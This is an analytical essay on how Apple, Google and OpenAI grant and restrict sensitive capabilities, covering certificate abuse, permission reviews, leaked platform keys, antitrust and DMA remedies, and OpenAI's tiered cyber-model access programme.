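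Revocation worked badly against these developers. Reuters (2019) investigated services such as TutuApp and AppValley, which offered pirated versions of Spotify, Minecraft and other apps. The services used certificates in the names of legitimate businesses, and several impersonated a subsidiary of China Mobile. After Reuters contacted Apple, some of them lost access, but they were running again on different certificates within days. Legitimate certificates were also sold on a black market, so losing one was a minor expense. Revocation had brought Facebook's offices to a halt by disabling the company's internal apps, but it did little to the pirates, who had no such apps.

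A company could also break the rules by serving its customers. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm, used an enterprise certificate to give clients its app. MacRumors' *Apple Disables Clearview AI's Developer Account After Violating Enterprise Certificate Rules* (2020) puts the number of organisations at more than 2,200, including the FBI, Walmart and the National Basketball Association. Clearview was using the app for its real business, but the certificate didn't cover distribution to customers. Apple disabled the account in February 2020 and gave the company 14 days to respond. A similar concern arises when a security firm uses a less restricted AI model on behalf of clients.

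The most serious known abuse came to light in June 2022, when the mobile-security company Lookout (2022) described spyware it named Hermit. Lookout attributed Hermit to the Italian vendor RCS Lab and to Tykelab, a firm it suspected of being a front. It found signs of the spyware in Kazakhstan, Italy and north-eastern Syria. Lookout examined the Android version and knew of an iPhone version, but could not get a copy of the latter.

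A week later, Google's *Spyware vendor targets users in Italy and Kazakhstan* filled that gap. The attack started with a link. In some cases, Google believes, the attackers got the victim's internet provider to cut off mobile data, then sent a text message offering an app that would restore the connection. To distribute the app, they followed Apple's published instructions for in-house apps. It was signed by 3-1 Mobile SRL, a company in Apple's enterprise programme, so it satisfied every code-signing requirement on any iPhone.

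Google stresses that, even with the certificate, the app ran inside the sandbox under the same technical restrictions as any App Store app. The attackers therefore had to find or buy exploits to get past those restrictions. The app carried six, two of which Google believes were for flaws unknown to Apple when the attackers first used them. One component could then copy files such as the WhatsApp database. But the app never went through App Store review, which might have caught a fake mobile-operator app full of exploits.

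In all of these cases, the public learned of the abuse from journalists or outside researchers. This may be partly because Apple has little reason to announce the offenders it catches itself. After TechCrunch published its findings, Apple said it was continuously evaluating cases of misuse, but did not explain how the apps had escaped notice or whether it ran routine audits. Reuters reported that Apple could not track the distribution of certificates in real time.

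### What Apple changed

Apple first responded by announcing in February 2019 that, by the end of the month, all developers would need two-factor authentication, which requires both a password and a code sent to a phone. This makes it harder to take over a legitimate company's account, but doesn't stop an applicant from enrolling under a false name or a member from knowingly breaking the rules.

The entry requirements are now much stricter. Apple accepts only organisations with at least 100 employees, and each must pass an interview and a "continuous evaluation process". Applicants must show that the App Store and Apple's other distribution methods would not meet their needs, and must have systems that let only employees download the apps. Apple verifies each organisation again when it renews its membership, whereas Uber apparently never had to justify its access more than once.

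These rules should stop many impostors. They would not have excluded Facebook or Google, which had far more than 100 employees and a real need for internal apps. Stopping misuse by companies like these depends largely on the continuous evaluation, which Apple describes in little detail.

The stricter checks also affect organisations that have done nothing wrong. *Apple's quest to discontinue enterprise accounts* (2023), a developer's account of the new renewal questions, objects that TestFlight, the alternative Apple recommends, allows only 100 internal testers and can't be used to distribute an internal tool permanently. In *Apple Developer Enterprise Program Enrollment*, an applicant on Apple's forum says Apple rejected its request for employee-only apps without giving a specific reason, and several support cases brought no clear answer.

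When a member leaves the programme voluntarily, Apple lets the member's software run for 90 days after the membership expires, which leaves time to move to another distribution method. Revocation for misuse still invalidates everything signed with the certificate, as it did in 2019.

Since iOS 18, Apple has also required anyone who installs an in-house app by hand to restart the device before it will trust the app's profile. Apps that an employer installs through a device-management service are exempt. The change is well aimed, because members of the public who download pirated games or fake banking apps normally install them by hand.

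Abuse has continued. In 2025, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a malicious version of TikTok for the iPhone whose enterprise profile named a petrochemical company in Tianjin. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reproduces the profile, which is set to be valid on all devices. daily.dev's *FakeWallet crypto stealer spreading in the App Store* summarises later Kaspersky research on 26 phishing apps that had passed App Store review. The apps sent people to imitation App Store pages, which used enterprise profiles to deliver altered cryptocurrency wallets that stole recovery phrases. The campaign had been running since at least autumn 2025.

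## Android's sensitive permissions: stated purposes and signing keys

Apple controls the iPhone's operating system and its main app store, so it made every grant described so far. On Android, several parties share those decisions. Google develops the operating system and runs Google Play, Android's main app store. Phone makers such as Samsung adapt the system to their devices and choose which apps come preinstalled. Users can also get apps from other stores, where Google Play's rules don't apply.

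### Who grants what

An Android app lists the permissions it wants in its manifest, a file inside the app. Each permission has a protection level, which determines who can grant it. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes most of the levels in this table. Privileged permissions mainly concern phone makers, and Google documents them separately.

| Level | Example | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
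| Normal | Connecting to the internet | The system, automatically at installation |
| Runtime, or "dangerous" | Reading contacts, using the microphone | The user, in a prompt while the app is running |
| Special | Drawing over other apps | The user, with a switch in the system settings |
| Signature | Reading the system's configuration | The system, automatically, if the signing certificates match |
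| Privileged | Managing the device's user profiles | The phone maker, for preinstalled apps that it lists by name |

Android grants a signature permission, without a prompt or a reviewer, when the app's signing certificate matches that of the software that defines the permission. A company with two apps can use this to let them share data while keeping everyone else's apps out. The operating system also defines signature permissions. To get those, an app must be signed with the platform key, the secret key the phone maker uses to sign the core of the system.

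Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions*, part of the compatibility rules for phone makers, allows privileged permissions only for preinstalled apps, and only if the phone maker has put them on a list for that app. Makers once had little control over which privileged permissions a preinstalled app received, according to Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist*. Since Android 9 they have had to grant or deny each one explicitly, and a phone won't start if its list omits any. The list resembles Apple's managed entitlements because it ties a particular power to a particular app, but an outside developer who wants an app listed has to persuade a phone maker to preinstall it.

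Google Play adds its own policy to these controls. Android lets an app ask the user for access to text messages, but Google decides whether an app in its store may ask. For the most sensitive permissions it uses declared-use review, in which the developer states a purpose and Google approves or rejects it. The review applies only to apps in the store, so an app that fails it can still use the permission if people install it from somewhere else.

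### The restriction on text messages and call logs

Google had good reason not to rely on the prompt alone. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* explains that inattentive users gave these permissions to any app that asked and rarely withdrew them, which left many apps with full access to messages and call history they no longer needed. On 8 October 2018, Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced that only a user's default texting app could read text messages and only the default calling app could read the call log. Google would begin enforcing the rule 90 days later.

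Under the default-app rule, access depends on the user's choice as well as the developer's stated purpose, because only the user can make an app the default. The current policy requires an app to be the default before it prompts for the permission, and to stop using the permission as soon as the user picks another app. Access should therefore end when the reason for it does, even if no one at Google notices the change.

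But many apps used messages or call logs without being anyone's main messaging or calling app. Their developers had to remove the permission or submit a Permissions Declaration Form. On this form the developer selects a use and, according to Google's instructions, ticks boxes to confirm the declaration is accurate.

Google may then grant a temporary exception if the app meets two conditions. The permission must serve the app's core function, meaning the main purpose without which the app would be "broken", and there must be no other way to provide that function. The app's description in the store also has to promote the function prominently. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, lists what reviewers considered:

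- whether ordinary users would see why such an app needs all of this data;
- how much the feature benefits the user;
- how important the permission is to the app's core function;
- the risk if every app with this use had the data;
- whether a narrower tool would do.

Google was approving types of use, and nothing on this list concerns who the developer is. Apple's enterprise programme had instead approved organisations and trusted them to keep to the permitted use. One of Google's current exceptions does depend on the applicant. An app that blocks text-message phishing must have a record of protecting users, supported by evidence such as analysts' reports and benchmark tests.

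Many developers had a narrower tool they could use instead, and in those cases users lost very little. An app that confirms a new user's phone number by text can use Google's SMS Retriever, which picks up the verification code without permission to read messages. An app that sends invitations can open the user's normal messaging app with the text already filled in.

### The apps that lost features

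The core-function test worked badly for apps that do many things. Tasker lets people automate their phones, for example by having an incoming call or text trigger another action. In its first refusal, which XDA Developers reproduces, Google found that automating calls and texts was not an eligible use. It also said that caller ID and syncing messages between devices were permitted uses, but unnecessary for Tasker's core function. Google later added device automation to its exceptions, and by 4 January 2019 it had approved Tasker.

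Google similarly refused EasyJoin Pro, which let people send texts from another device. It allowed companion apps for connected devices, but judged the feature unnecessary in an app that also shared files and clipboard contents. XDA Developers noted that developers might move the feature into a separate app, where it would be the core function, but that Google still might not approve it. Such a split would not make users' messages safer, since the same developer would have the same access.

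Cerberus, an anti-theft app, let owners send commands by text message to a lost phone that had no internet connection. Android Police (2019) reports that its makers chose to remove the permissions this required after Google refused them an exception. ACR Call Recorder had used the call log to match recordings with phone numbers. According to XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions*, this would no longer be possible. Google's guidance now lists call recorders and device locators among the uses it will not permit.

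Some of Google's refusals seem inconsistent with its own list of permitted uses. Sex workers use the app Ugly Mugs to screen calls and texts for dangerous clients. Google rejected its request for an exception, according to Android Authority's *Google's new permissions policy could cripple popular sex workers' safety app* (2019), although caller ID and spam-call blocking were already permitted uses. Google also suspended Titanium Backup after its makers tried to comply. SlashGear's *Popular Titanium Backup Android App Gets Booted From Google Play Store* quotes them as saying that they had removed the permissions but could not make the declaration form go away, despite several attempts.

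In *Improving the update process with your feedback*, Samat (2019), who ran product management for Android and Google Play, reports that the number of apps with access to this data had fallen by more than 98% by April 2019. Samat adds that the vast majority of these apps had switched to an alternative or dropped a minor function. Ahn (2020), in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, repeats the 98% figure and says the remaining 2% need the data for their core function. That is true almost by definition, because Google's policy was to remove apps that didn't. The figure is still good evidence that a store can take a permission away from nearly all the apps that have it within about six months, though it doesn't show how many of those apps had misused the data.

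Developers had complaints much like those about Apple. They found the form unclear and the appeals slow, and many suspected that no human had read their case. Samat replied that people already reviewed every sensitive decision, and promised fuller explanations and a larger appeals team.

Google has continued to tighten the rules. Its exceptions still cover backups, emergency alerts and apps that track spending through bank messages, among other uses. Another exception lets an app verify an account by placing a phone call and checking for it in the call log. Google points developers to newer tools that don't need the permission and will end this exception on 27 January 2027, whereas Uber's private entitlement stayed in place long after its purpose had ended.

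### Accessibility services and all-files access

Google now applies declared-use review to several other permissions. According to its *Preview* of 2026 policy changes, a new rule on contacts was due to take effect on 28 October. Under the rule, apps built for Android 17 or later may request the whole address book only if Android's narrower contact picker is not enough for their core function, and developers must explain why in a declaration.

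Accessibility services are harder to restrict. A screen reader for a blind person has to read whatever is on the screen, and other tools press buttons for people who can't. A thief would find both abilities useful. Google also lets apps that aren't made for people with disabilities use accessibility services, but under different conditions. If an app's core function is to support people with disabilities, its developer may declare it an accessibility tool, which exempts it from Google's rules on prominent disclosure and consent. The developer of any other app has to submit a declaration and a demonstration video, tell users how the app will use their data, and get their consent. Falsely declaring an app to be an accessibility tool would therefore avoid the disclosure and consent rules as well as provide a reason for access.

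Apps can also use accessibility services to get around other restrictions. A service that reads the screen can read a text message when the user opens it, even if Google has refused the app permission to read messages. Google's policy forbids developers from using such workarounds to obtain message or call data. The rule is sensible, but it depends on Google noticing breaches.

Since 28 January 2026, Google has also banned apps from using accessibility services to plan and carry out actions on their own. Google's *Preview* of the change justifies the ban on the grounds that such apps could change settings without permission or act without the user's knowledge. The ban applies even to honest developers, and it closes one route by which another company's AI agent could operate a phone.

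All-files access, which lets an app manage a phone's shared storage, led to a public dispute between Google and Nextcloud, whose software lets people store and share files on servers they choose. On Android 11 and later, an app that wants this access must pass a review before it can appear in Google Play, and the user must then turn the access on in the settings. Nextcloud says that in September 2024 Google refused an update to its Android app and told the company to remove the permission or use one of two narrower tools. Nextcloud answered that one of them, MediaStore, handles only media files, and that the other was meant for sharing Nextcloud's own files with other apps.

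Nextcloud appealed but received only standard replies. It needed to release bug fixes, so it dropped the permission from the Google Play version, whose users could then upload only photos and videos. The version in F-Droid, an independent app store, kept the permission and worked as before.

Google said its concern was security. Nextcloud accused it of favouring its own apps, which still had the permission. On 15 May 2025, after Nextcloud had complained publicly, Google offered to restore the permission. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* connects the reversal with the public criticism. The reversal suggests that the refusal was a mistake even under Google's own rules, since an app for synchronising files plainly needs access to them. It is weaker evidence of favouritism, because the reviewer could have refused after misunderstanding how the app worked,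 which is what Nextcloud itself thought had happened. Nextcloud also had nearly a million users supporting it, and a smaller developer with an equally good case might still be waiting for the permission.

### What a reviewer cannot see

In these reviews, Google can compare the developer's statement with the store listing and the app's behaviour. Tasker's refusal letter, for example, mentioned features that the reviewer had been unable to verify. But a reviewer can't see what a company does with messages once they are on its servers. Suppose two budgeting apps both read bank messages to track spending, but one also sells the data. Their developers could submit identical forms and demonstrate identical features. Google forbids such sales, and if it discovers them, it can suspend the app or close the developer's account for deceptive use.

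Samat reported that bad-faith developers often came back after their accounts were closed, using new accounts or other people's accounts. In April 2026, Google (2026) told developers that they may not share login details or buy and sell accounts on outside marketplaces. Official account transfers now take at least seven days, which gives the owner time to cancel an attempted takeover. Google has also begun to require Android developers to verify their identity. These measures make it harder to take over another developer's good standing, but they can't show whether an identified developer is telling the truth about an app's purpose.

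### The leaked platform keys

Android grants signature permissions based on the key that signed the app and doesn't ask for a purpose, so a developer can't get one by lying. The protection depends on keeping the key secret, and several phone makers failed to do so. On 30 November 2022 Google published a report by Łukasz Siewierski, one of its malware analysts, about malware that carried valid platform signatures. According to Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), the report contained ten platform certificates.

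Google published fingerprints of the malware files without naming the phone makers. The news site 9to5Google used VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, to trace some of the files to Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek, Revoview and szroco, which makes Walmart's Onn tablets.

flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised* quotes Google's explanation of what such a signature allows. The central "android" application runs under a highly privileged user ID, `android.uid.system`, which has access to user data. Any other app with the same signature can declare that it wants to run under this ID too, and then has the same level of access. The user doesn't have to approve anything. Even the private entitlement that Apple gave Uber covered only one function, whereas a platform signature could give an attacker control of practically the whole phone.

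Phone makers had also signed some ordinary apps with these keys, including Samsung's assistant Bixby on at least some phones. An attacker could add malware to a copy of Bixby and sign it with the leaked key, and Android would accept it as an update.

The attacker still had to get the file onto the phone. Ts'o (2022), in *Cryptographic signing of software is security theater*, notes that most phones download updates only from the stores set up on them. Ts'o, who works for Google but not on Android, thought a spy agency might manage to trick the phone of one journalist or dissident, but doubted that every Samsung phone had been compromised. Rapid7 adds that makers use different keys for system updates, so an attacker could not use the leaked ones to push out a malicious version of Android. Google said it had no indication that the malware had ever been in its store.

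How the keys leaked is unknown. Rapid7 concluded that they may have been widely available, because the samples it examined were adware, which is fairly crude. It had first reasoned that only a sophisticated attacker could have obtained the keys. SC Media also lists more dangerous samples, including programs that steal information. Some of the files had been on VirusTotal since 2016, so the leak may have been six years old when it became public.

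### Why the keys were hard to replace

Apple can revoke an enterprise certificate through a server that iPhones check. An Android phone compares an app's signature with a certificate in its own system software, so to revoke that certificate the maker has to change the software on each phone. Ts'o thought the simplest remedy would be a full system update that also replaced the preinstalled apps. Phones that no longer receive updates can't be fixed this way, and 9to5Google advised their owners to buy newer ones.

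Changing the key of an individual app is also awkward. Android normally accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed app, which keeps impostors out but ties the developer to the old key. Google later added key rotation, which lets a developer use the old key to authorize a new one. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1* describes how this has worked since Android 13. By default, phones running Android 12 or earlier ignore the new key and continue to use the original. Before Android 12, two apps that had each moved to a different new key could fail to get a signature permission they were meant to share.

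According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*, a developer can mark an old certificate as still trusted for signature permissions, so other apps signed with the old key keep their access. This is convenient after a routine key change, but if the old key was stolen, the thief would keep access too.

Google advised the makers to replace their platform keys and find out how the keys had leaked. It also urged all Android makers to sign far fewer apps with platform keys. Google added detection of the malware to Play Protect, its built-in scanner for Android, and to the tests it runs on makers' system software. It said the makers had acted promptly once told. 9to5Google dates the first report to May 2022, but Rapid7 says Siewierski filed it on 11 November.

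Android Central's *Leaked Android certificates left millions of smartphones vulnerable to malware* reports that Samsung said it had issued security updates since 2016 and knew of no incidents. But 9to5Google found that some Samsung apps from the previous few days were still signed with leaked keys. If Samsung knew about the problem in 2016, it kept using a leaked key for about six years.

A false declaration and a stolen key need different remedies. Google can close the account of a developer who lies to it, and the developer's app has only the permissions it requested. Someone with a stolen platform key can sign any number of apps without an account. The device maker has no individual grant to withdraw, and it can't simply reject the key because its own apps depend on it. The key also doesn't expire after a few hours or days, as a short-lived credential would.

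Since Android 15, the key has not been enough by itself. According to Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist*, an app that didn't come with the phone can get one of the system's signature permissions only if it has the platform signature and the maker has listed that app and that permission by name. A similar list covers apps that run under the system's user ID, and according to Android Open Source Project, an app that tries to do so without being listed can't be installed. These rules should stop most malware of the kind Siewierski found. They probably wouldn't stop a doctored update to Bixby, since they restrict only apps that were not preinstalled.

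The lists also create work for legitimate companies that had relied on the signature alone. 42Gears, which sells software for managing companies' devices, warned customers that its tools could lose critical permissions on Android 15 unless the phone maker had listed them. It recommended postponing the upgrade until it could confirm the listing.

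## Legal and public challenges to Apple's and Google's control

The controls that keep malware off a phone also affect which companies can compete with the company that controls its operating system. Apple sells its own watch, headphones and payment service, and it decides how much of the iPhone rival products may use. Google has similar power over Android. When either company restricts access, it usually cites security. The risk it describes is often real, but that doesn't show that the restriction was necessary or that the company would have imposed it on its own products.

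### Parental controls and Screen Time

In 2018 Apple built Screen Time, a free set of parental controls, into the iPhone. Around the same time, it began removing or restricting competing apps. An analysis by The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower, cited in Kidscreen's *Apple cracks down on parental control apps* (2019), found that Apple had done this to 11 of the 17 most downloaded of these apps.

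Apple defended the removals in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019). The apps used mobile device management (MDM), which lets employers control staff phones remotely. MDM can expose a phone's location, email accounts and browsing history, and Apple said hackers could exploit it. Apple denied that competition played any part in the removals. It said it had given the developers 30 days to submit a compliant version, and that other companies' parental-control apps were still in the store.

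The developers disputed Apple's account. Michael Tsai, who collects reports about Apple on his blog, quotes one who said the removal came without warning. Two developers complained to the European Union's competition office, and the security company Kaspersky complained to Russia's. OurPact, the maker of one of the most popular of these apps, accused Apple of misleading the public, according to iDrop News' *Parental Control App Developer Accuses Apple of ‘Misleading’ Statements*.

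The timing partly supports both sides. Apple says it started looking into this use of MDM in early 2017 and changed its guidelines that summer, about a year before it announced Screen Time. So it probably didn't invent the security concern to protect its new product. But it seems to have enforced the rule mainly once it had that product, and it offered its rivals no purpose-built way to block apps on a child's phone.

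In June 2019, about five weeks after calling this use of MDM "incredibly risky", Apple again let parental-control apps use it, under strict privacy conditions (Tsai, 2019, *Apple Reverses Course on MDM and Parental Control Apps*). MDM was just as powerful in June as in April, so Apple must have thought that rules about data could contain much of the risk. It could have tried those rules before removing the apps. Russia's competition authority ruled in 2020 that Apple had abused its position, and later fined it about $12 million.

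In 2021, Apple introduced a better solution, the Family Controls interface. Apps that use it don't need the broad access that MDM gives, and they can work with coded tokens instead of the names of the apps a child uses. Apple's security concern and its rivals' complaint had seemed to conflict largely because Apple had not yet built such a tool for other companies.

### The entitlement to link to outside payments

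Apple typically takes 15% to 30% of what people pay for digital goods inside apps. It used to ban apps from linking to a website where the same goods might cost less. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. The next year Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, found that Apple had not broken federal antitrust law but that its ban on links violated the state's unfair-competition law. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting the links.

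Apple complied in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but it made the link an entitlement that developers had to request. According to the news site iClarified, the account holder had to submit a form naming the app, the website and the payment provider. The link could appear on only one screen, away from any in-app purchase, and users saw a large warning before the link opened. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that members of Apple's partner programmes for video and news apps could not apply.

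Apple also charged a 27% commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of using the link, as another law firm, Perkins Coie, explains. A developer who would otherwise have paid 30% saved three percentage points but had to pay for payment processing. A case summary from the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association, says Apple's own analysis had shown that links would be uneconomic for virtually every developer.

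Some of these conditions could protect customers. Customers who see a warning know that they are leaving Apple's payment system, and a declared web address makes a scam easier to trace. The commission does nothing for security, but Apple had put it in the same entitlement, so a developer who accepted all the safety conditions still had to pay it.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. Apple then stopped requiring the entitlement for links in its American store. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but considered a total ban on commissions too punitive. It said Apple could charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links.

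Apple argues in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the original order did not mention commissions, as the appeals court acknowledged, and that a company can't be in contempt for violating an order's "spirit". Apple also says its commissions pay for the tools and store that developers rely on. Epic Games (2026) accuses Apple of suppressing competition to its payment system for well over a decade.

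The Supreme Court has agreed to decide only the question about contempt. Its docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists the argument for 11 January 2027. The decision will affect how useful such orders are against any gatekeeper. If a court can punish only what its order expressly forbids, a company ordered to drop one restriction can replace it with another that has much the same effect, and its opponents have to go back to court.

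Meanwhile, the lower court is deciding what Apple may charge. MacDailyNews' *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown* (2026) reports that Apple proposed 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and some partner programmes, and 5% for small businesses. Epic argues that the justified rate could be close to zero, which is what Apple charges for now. The two companies also dispute the evidence. *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Apple withheld more than 99% of the 122,884 documents found using agreed search terms, on the grounds that they were not responsive to Epic's request.

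### The Digital Markets Act

The American case concerned one restriction, while the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes a general duty on the largest platforms to open their systems. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, designated Apple's iOS under the act in September 2023.

According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Apple to give other companies free and effective access to the hardware and software features that its own products and services use. Apple may restrict this access to protect the integrity of the phone, but only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". Apple has to justify any such restriction, whereas a developer who wants an ordinary managed entitlement has to persuade Apple to grant it.

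The decision applies the duty to nine features used by connected devices. For example, an Apple Watch can show the pictures in a notification and let its wearer reply, while other companies' watches can't. AirPods switch to whichever device is playing sound, and only Apple's devices can obtain the phone's saved Wi-Fi passwords. Apple must offer rivals equally effective versions of all nine features without adding steps for the user. When Apple adds a function to one of these features for its own products, it must make that function available to rivals too.

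Apple's strongest objection is about privacy. Notifications contain private messages, and a list of saved Wi-Fi networks can reveal where someone has been. Apple said in December 2024 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had made 15 requests for access under the act. The concern is reasonable given how Facebook used its enterprise certificate. On Wi-Fi, the Commission says Apple may apply the same user controls and permissions to other companies' devices as it does to its own, so it can keep a consent prompt if its own watch has one. Consent won't protect people who misunderstand what they are sharing, but that is true of other phone prompts as well.

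Apple called the interoperability rules bad for its products and users, as MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025) reports, and challenged them in the EU's General Court. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, thought the rules were too weak. Its *DMA* (2025) criticises the long deadlines and the limited duty to document Apple's interfaces.

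The decision did not assess whether Apple had broken the law, so it included no fine. The Commission handles breaches separately, and in April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how apps in the EU could point customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple appealed. Under its current terms, set out in *Communication and promotion of offers on the App Store in the EU*, any developer who accepts an addendum to their contract gets the link entitlement.

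In January 2026, the Commission also opened a case to give rival AI services access to the Android features that Google's own assistant, Gemini, uses. Google's ban on apps that use accessibility services to act on their own took effect the day after the case opened. The Commission's list of resources for developers includes its decision in the case, which covers how Android must work with AI services.

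### Browser engines

For years Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit, the engine that turns a web page's code into what the user sees, so Chrome on an iPhone was Google's interface running on Apple's engine. Apple had a serious security argument for the rule. An engine runs code from any website a person visits, and a fast one needs memory that is both writable and executable, which Apple otherwise reserves for its own software. A single engine also lets Apple fix a flaw in every browser at once. But the rule kept rivals from offering web features on the iPhone that Apple had chosen not to build.

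The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the largest platforms to require that browsers use the platform's own browser engine. In March 2024 Apple introduced an entitlement that lets approved browsers in the EU use a different one. Its published criteria are unusually specific. An engine must pass 90% of one public set of web tests and 80% of another, and its maker must commit to fixing vulnerabilities promptly. Anyone can run the tests, so Apple would find it hard to reject a good engine on a pretext.

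Even so, by mid-2025 no major browser maker had released an iPhone browser with its own engine. One obstacle was that the permission covered only the EU, so a company would have had to maintain one app there and another, built on WebKit, for most of the world. Clear criteria don't help applicants much if the permission is too narrow to justify the expense of using it.

### Contactless payments

In 2020 the Commission began investigating Apple under ordinary EU competition law, not the DMA, because Apple let only Apple Pay use the iPhone's short-range radio to pay in shops. Apple cited security as the reason for the restriction. In July 2024 Apple settled the case with commitments on contactless payments that bind it for ten years, and the Commission made no finding that Apple had broken the law.

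Apple agreed to let rival payment apps in the European Economic Area use this function free of charge. It must judge all applicants by the same objective criteria, and users can choose a rival app as their default. A trustee monitors Apple's compliance, and developers can raise disputes through a separate procedure.

The DMA decision of March 2025 also covers the short-range radio, but for other uses, such as reading a bank card or loading payment details onto a ring or bracelet. The decision relied on a duty already in the law and took six months to specify terms for nine features, while the competition case took four years to open one function.

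### Identity checks for Android developers

In August 2025 Google announced that all developers of apps for certified Android devices would have to verify their identity and register their apps, even if they never used Google Play. Until then, Google had largely limited its vetting to Google Play.

Google opened verification to every developer in March 2026 and began requiring it on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the requirement will expand worldwide from January 2027. It will apply first to seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and over several months to every other source.

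The stated purpose of verification is to stop criminals who pressure people into installing malicious apps. Google said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those on the internet outside app stores) than on Google Play. A later Google post, summarised by daily.dev, put the figure at 90 times. These ratios are good evidence that sideloading is riskier, but they don't show how many people lost money or how much of the malware an identity check would prevent. Verification should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. It will be less effective against criminals who can borrow or buy someone else's identity, as the pirates with Apple enterprise certificates did.

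A campaign called Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms, show government identification and provide evidence of their signing keys. Someone who writes software for dissidents may have good reason to refuse. F-Droid, the independent store that kept the full version of Nextcloud's app, distributes open-source apps by many volunteers. It said it could neither make the volunteers register nor claim their apps as its own. Keep Android Open quotes F-Droid as calling the plan an "existential threat".

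Google made two main concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing identification. Google first limited these accounts to 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow". They must turn on a developer setting, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They can then allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. People who install apps from a computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait.

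The delay is a sensible defence against scams because a caller who can keep a frightened victim on the phone for an hour will find it harder to do so for a day. The process also undercuts the campaign's claim that users cannot opt out. F-Droid's existing users can complete it once and carry on, though the store may struggle to attract new users, who must wait a day for their first app. In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, but they probably care far more about sideloading than most phone owners do.

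Google says registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs, so most people will notice little change. That figure doesn't answer F-Droid's concerns, because apps with small audiences barely affect the percentage. Registration also gives Google influence over apps in competing stores. If Google withdraws a developer's verification, the developer could lose normal installation everywhere at once, even in stores that had no complaint about the developer.

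### Remedies against a gatekeeper

The most detailed remedy so far is the Commission's second decision of March 2025, which covers how Apple handles requests for access to iPhone and iPad features. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) describes the decision's aim as streamlining that process. Apple has to meet deadlines at each stage and give reasons when it refuses. A developer who disagrees can ask for an internal review and then for non-binding conciliation. Apple also publishes a tracker of requests made since 20 May 2025 by developers who agree to be listed.

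These rules address the complaints on Apple's developer forum about delay and silence. But they don't cover the Mac, so they would not have helped the maker of rewindDV, a Mac app. Where the rules don't apply, publicity is often a developer's best way to appeal. Apple changed its position on parental controls after press coverage, and Google did the same with Nextcloud.

Requiring a gatekeeper to meet deadlines and give reasons makes its decisions easier to challenge, but someone still has to judge whether its security argument is sound, and the gatekeeper knows far more about its own system than a regulator does. Equal treatment partly avoids this problem, because the Commission doesn't need to judge the danger of sharing Wi-Fi passwords if it can require Apple to apply the same safeguards to its own watch. This works only where the gatekeeper has a competing product, and a company can also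 comply by not offering a feature at all. In 2024 Apple withheld iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, from users in the EU and blamed the DMA.

Court remedies can also take years to have an effect. Epic won its order in September 2021, but developers could not use links free of Apple's commission until the contempt ruling in the spring of 2025. Even if Apple eventually has to accept a rate near zero, it will have kept most of its commission for more than three years after the order.

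## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted people and organisations models that refuse less security work. Apple has been refining its entitlements for years, whereas OpenAI built this programme between February and November 2026 and changed the tiers, models and entry conditions several times in that period. Since August, its two tiers have been called Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and exploit research.

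### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then considered its most capable model for cyber work. It used automated monitors to detect suspicious activity and expected them to disrupt some honest developers' work. Individuals could reduce these disruptions by passing an automated identity check, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, aimed at teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

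In April OpenAI added more tiers. Customers in the highest ones could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes scaling the programme to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams, which are probably planned numbers rather than counts of those already admitted. OpenAI wanted objective criteria for entry, and said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An OpenAI employee told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to AISI and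 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its abilities and safeguards.

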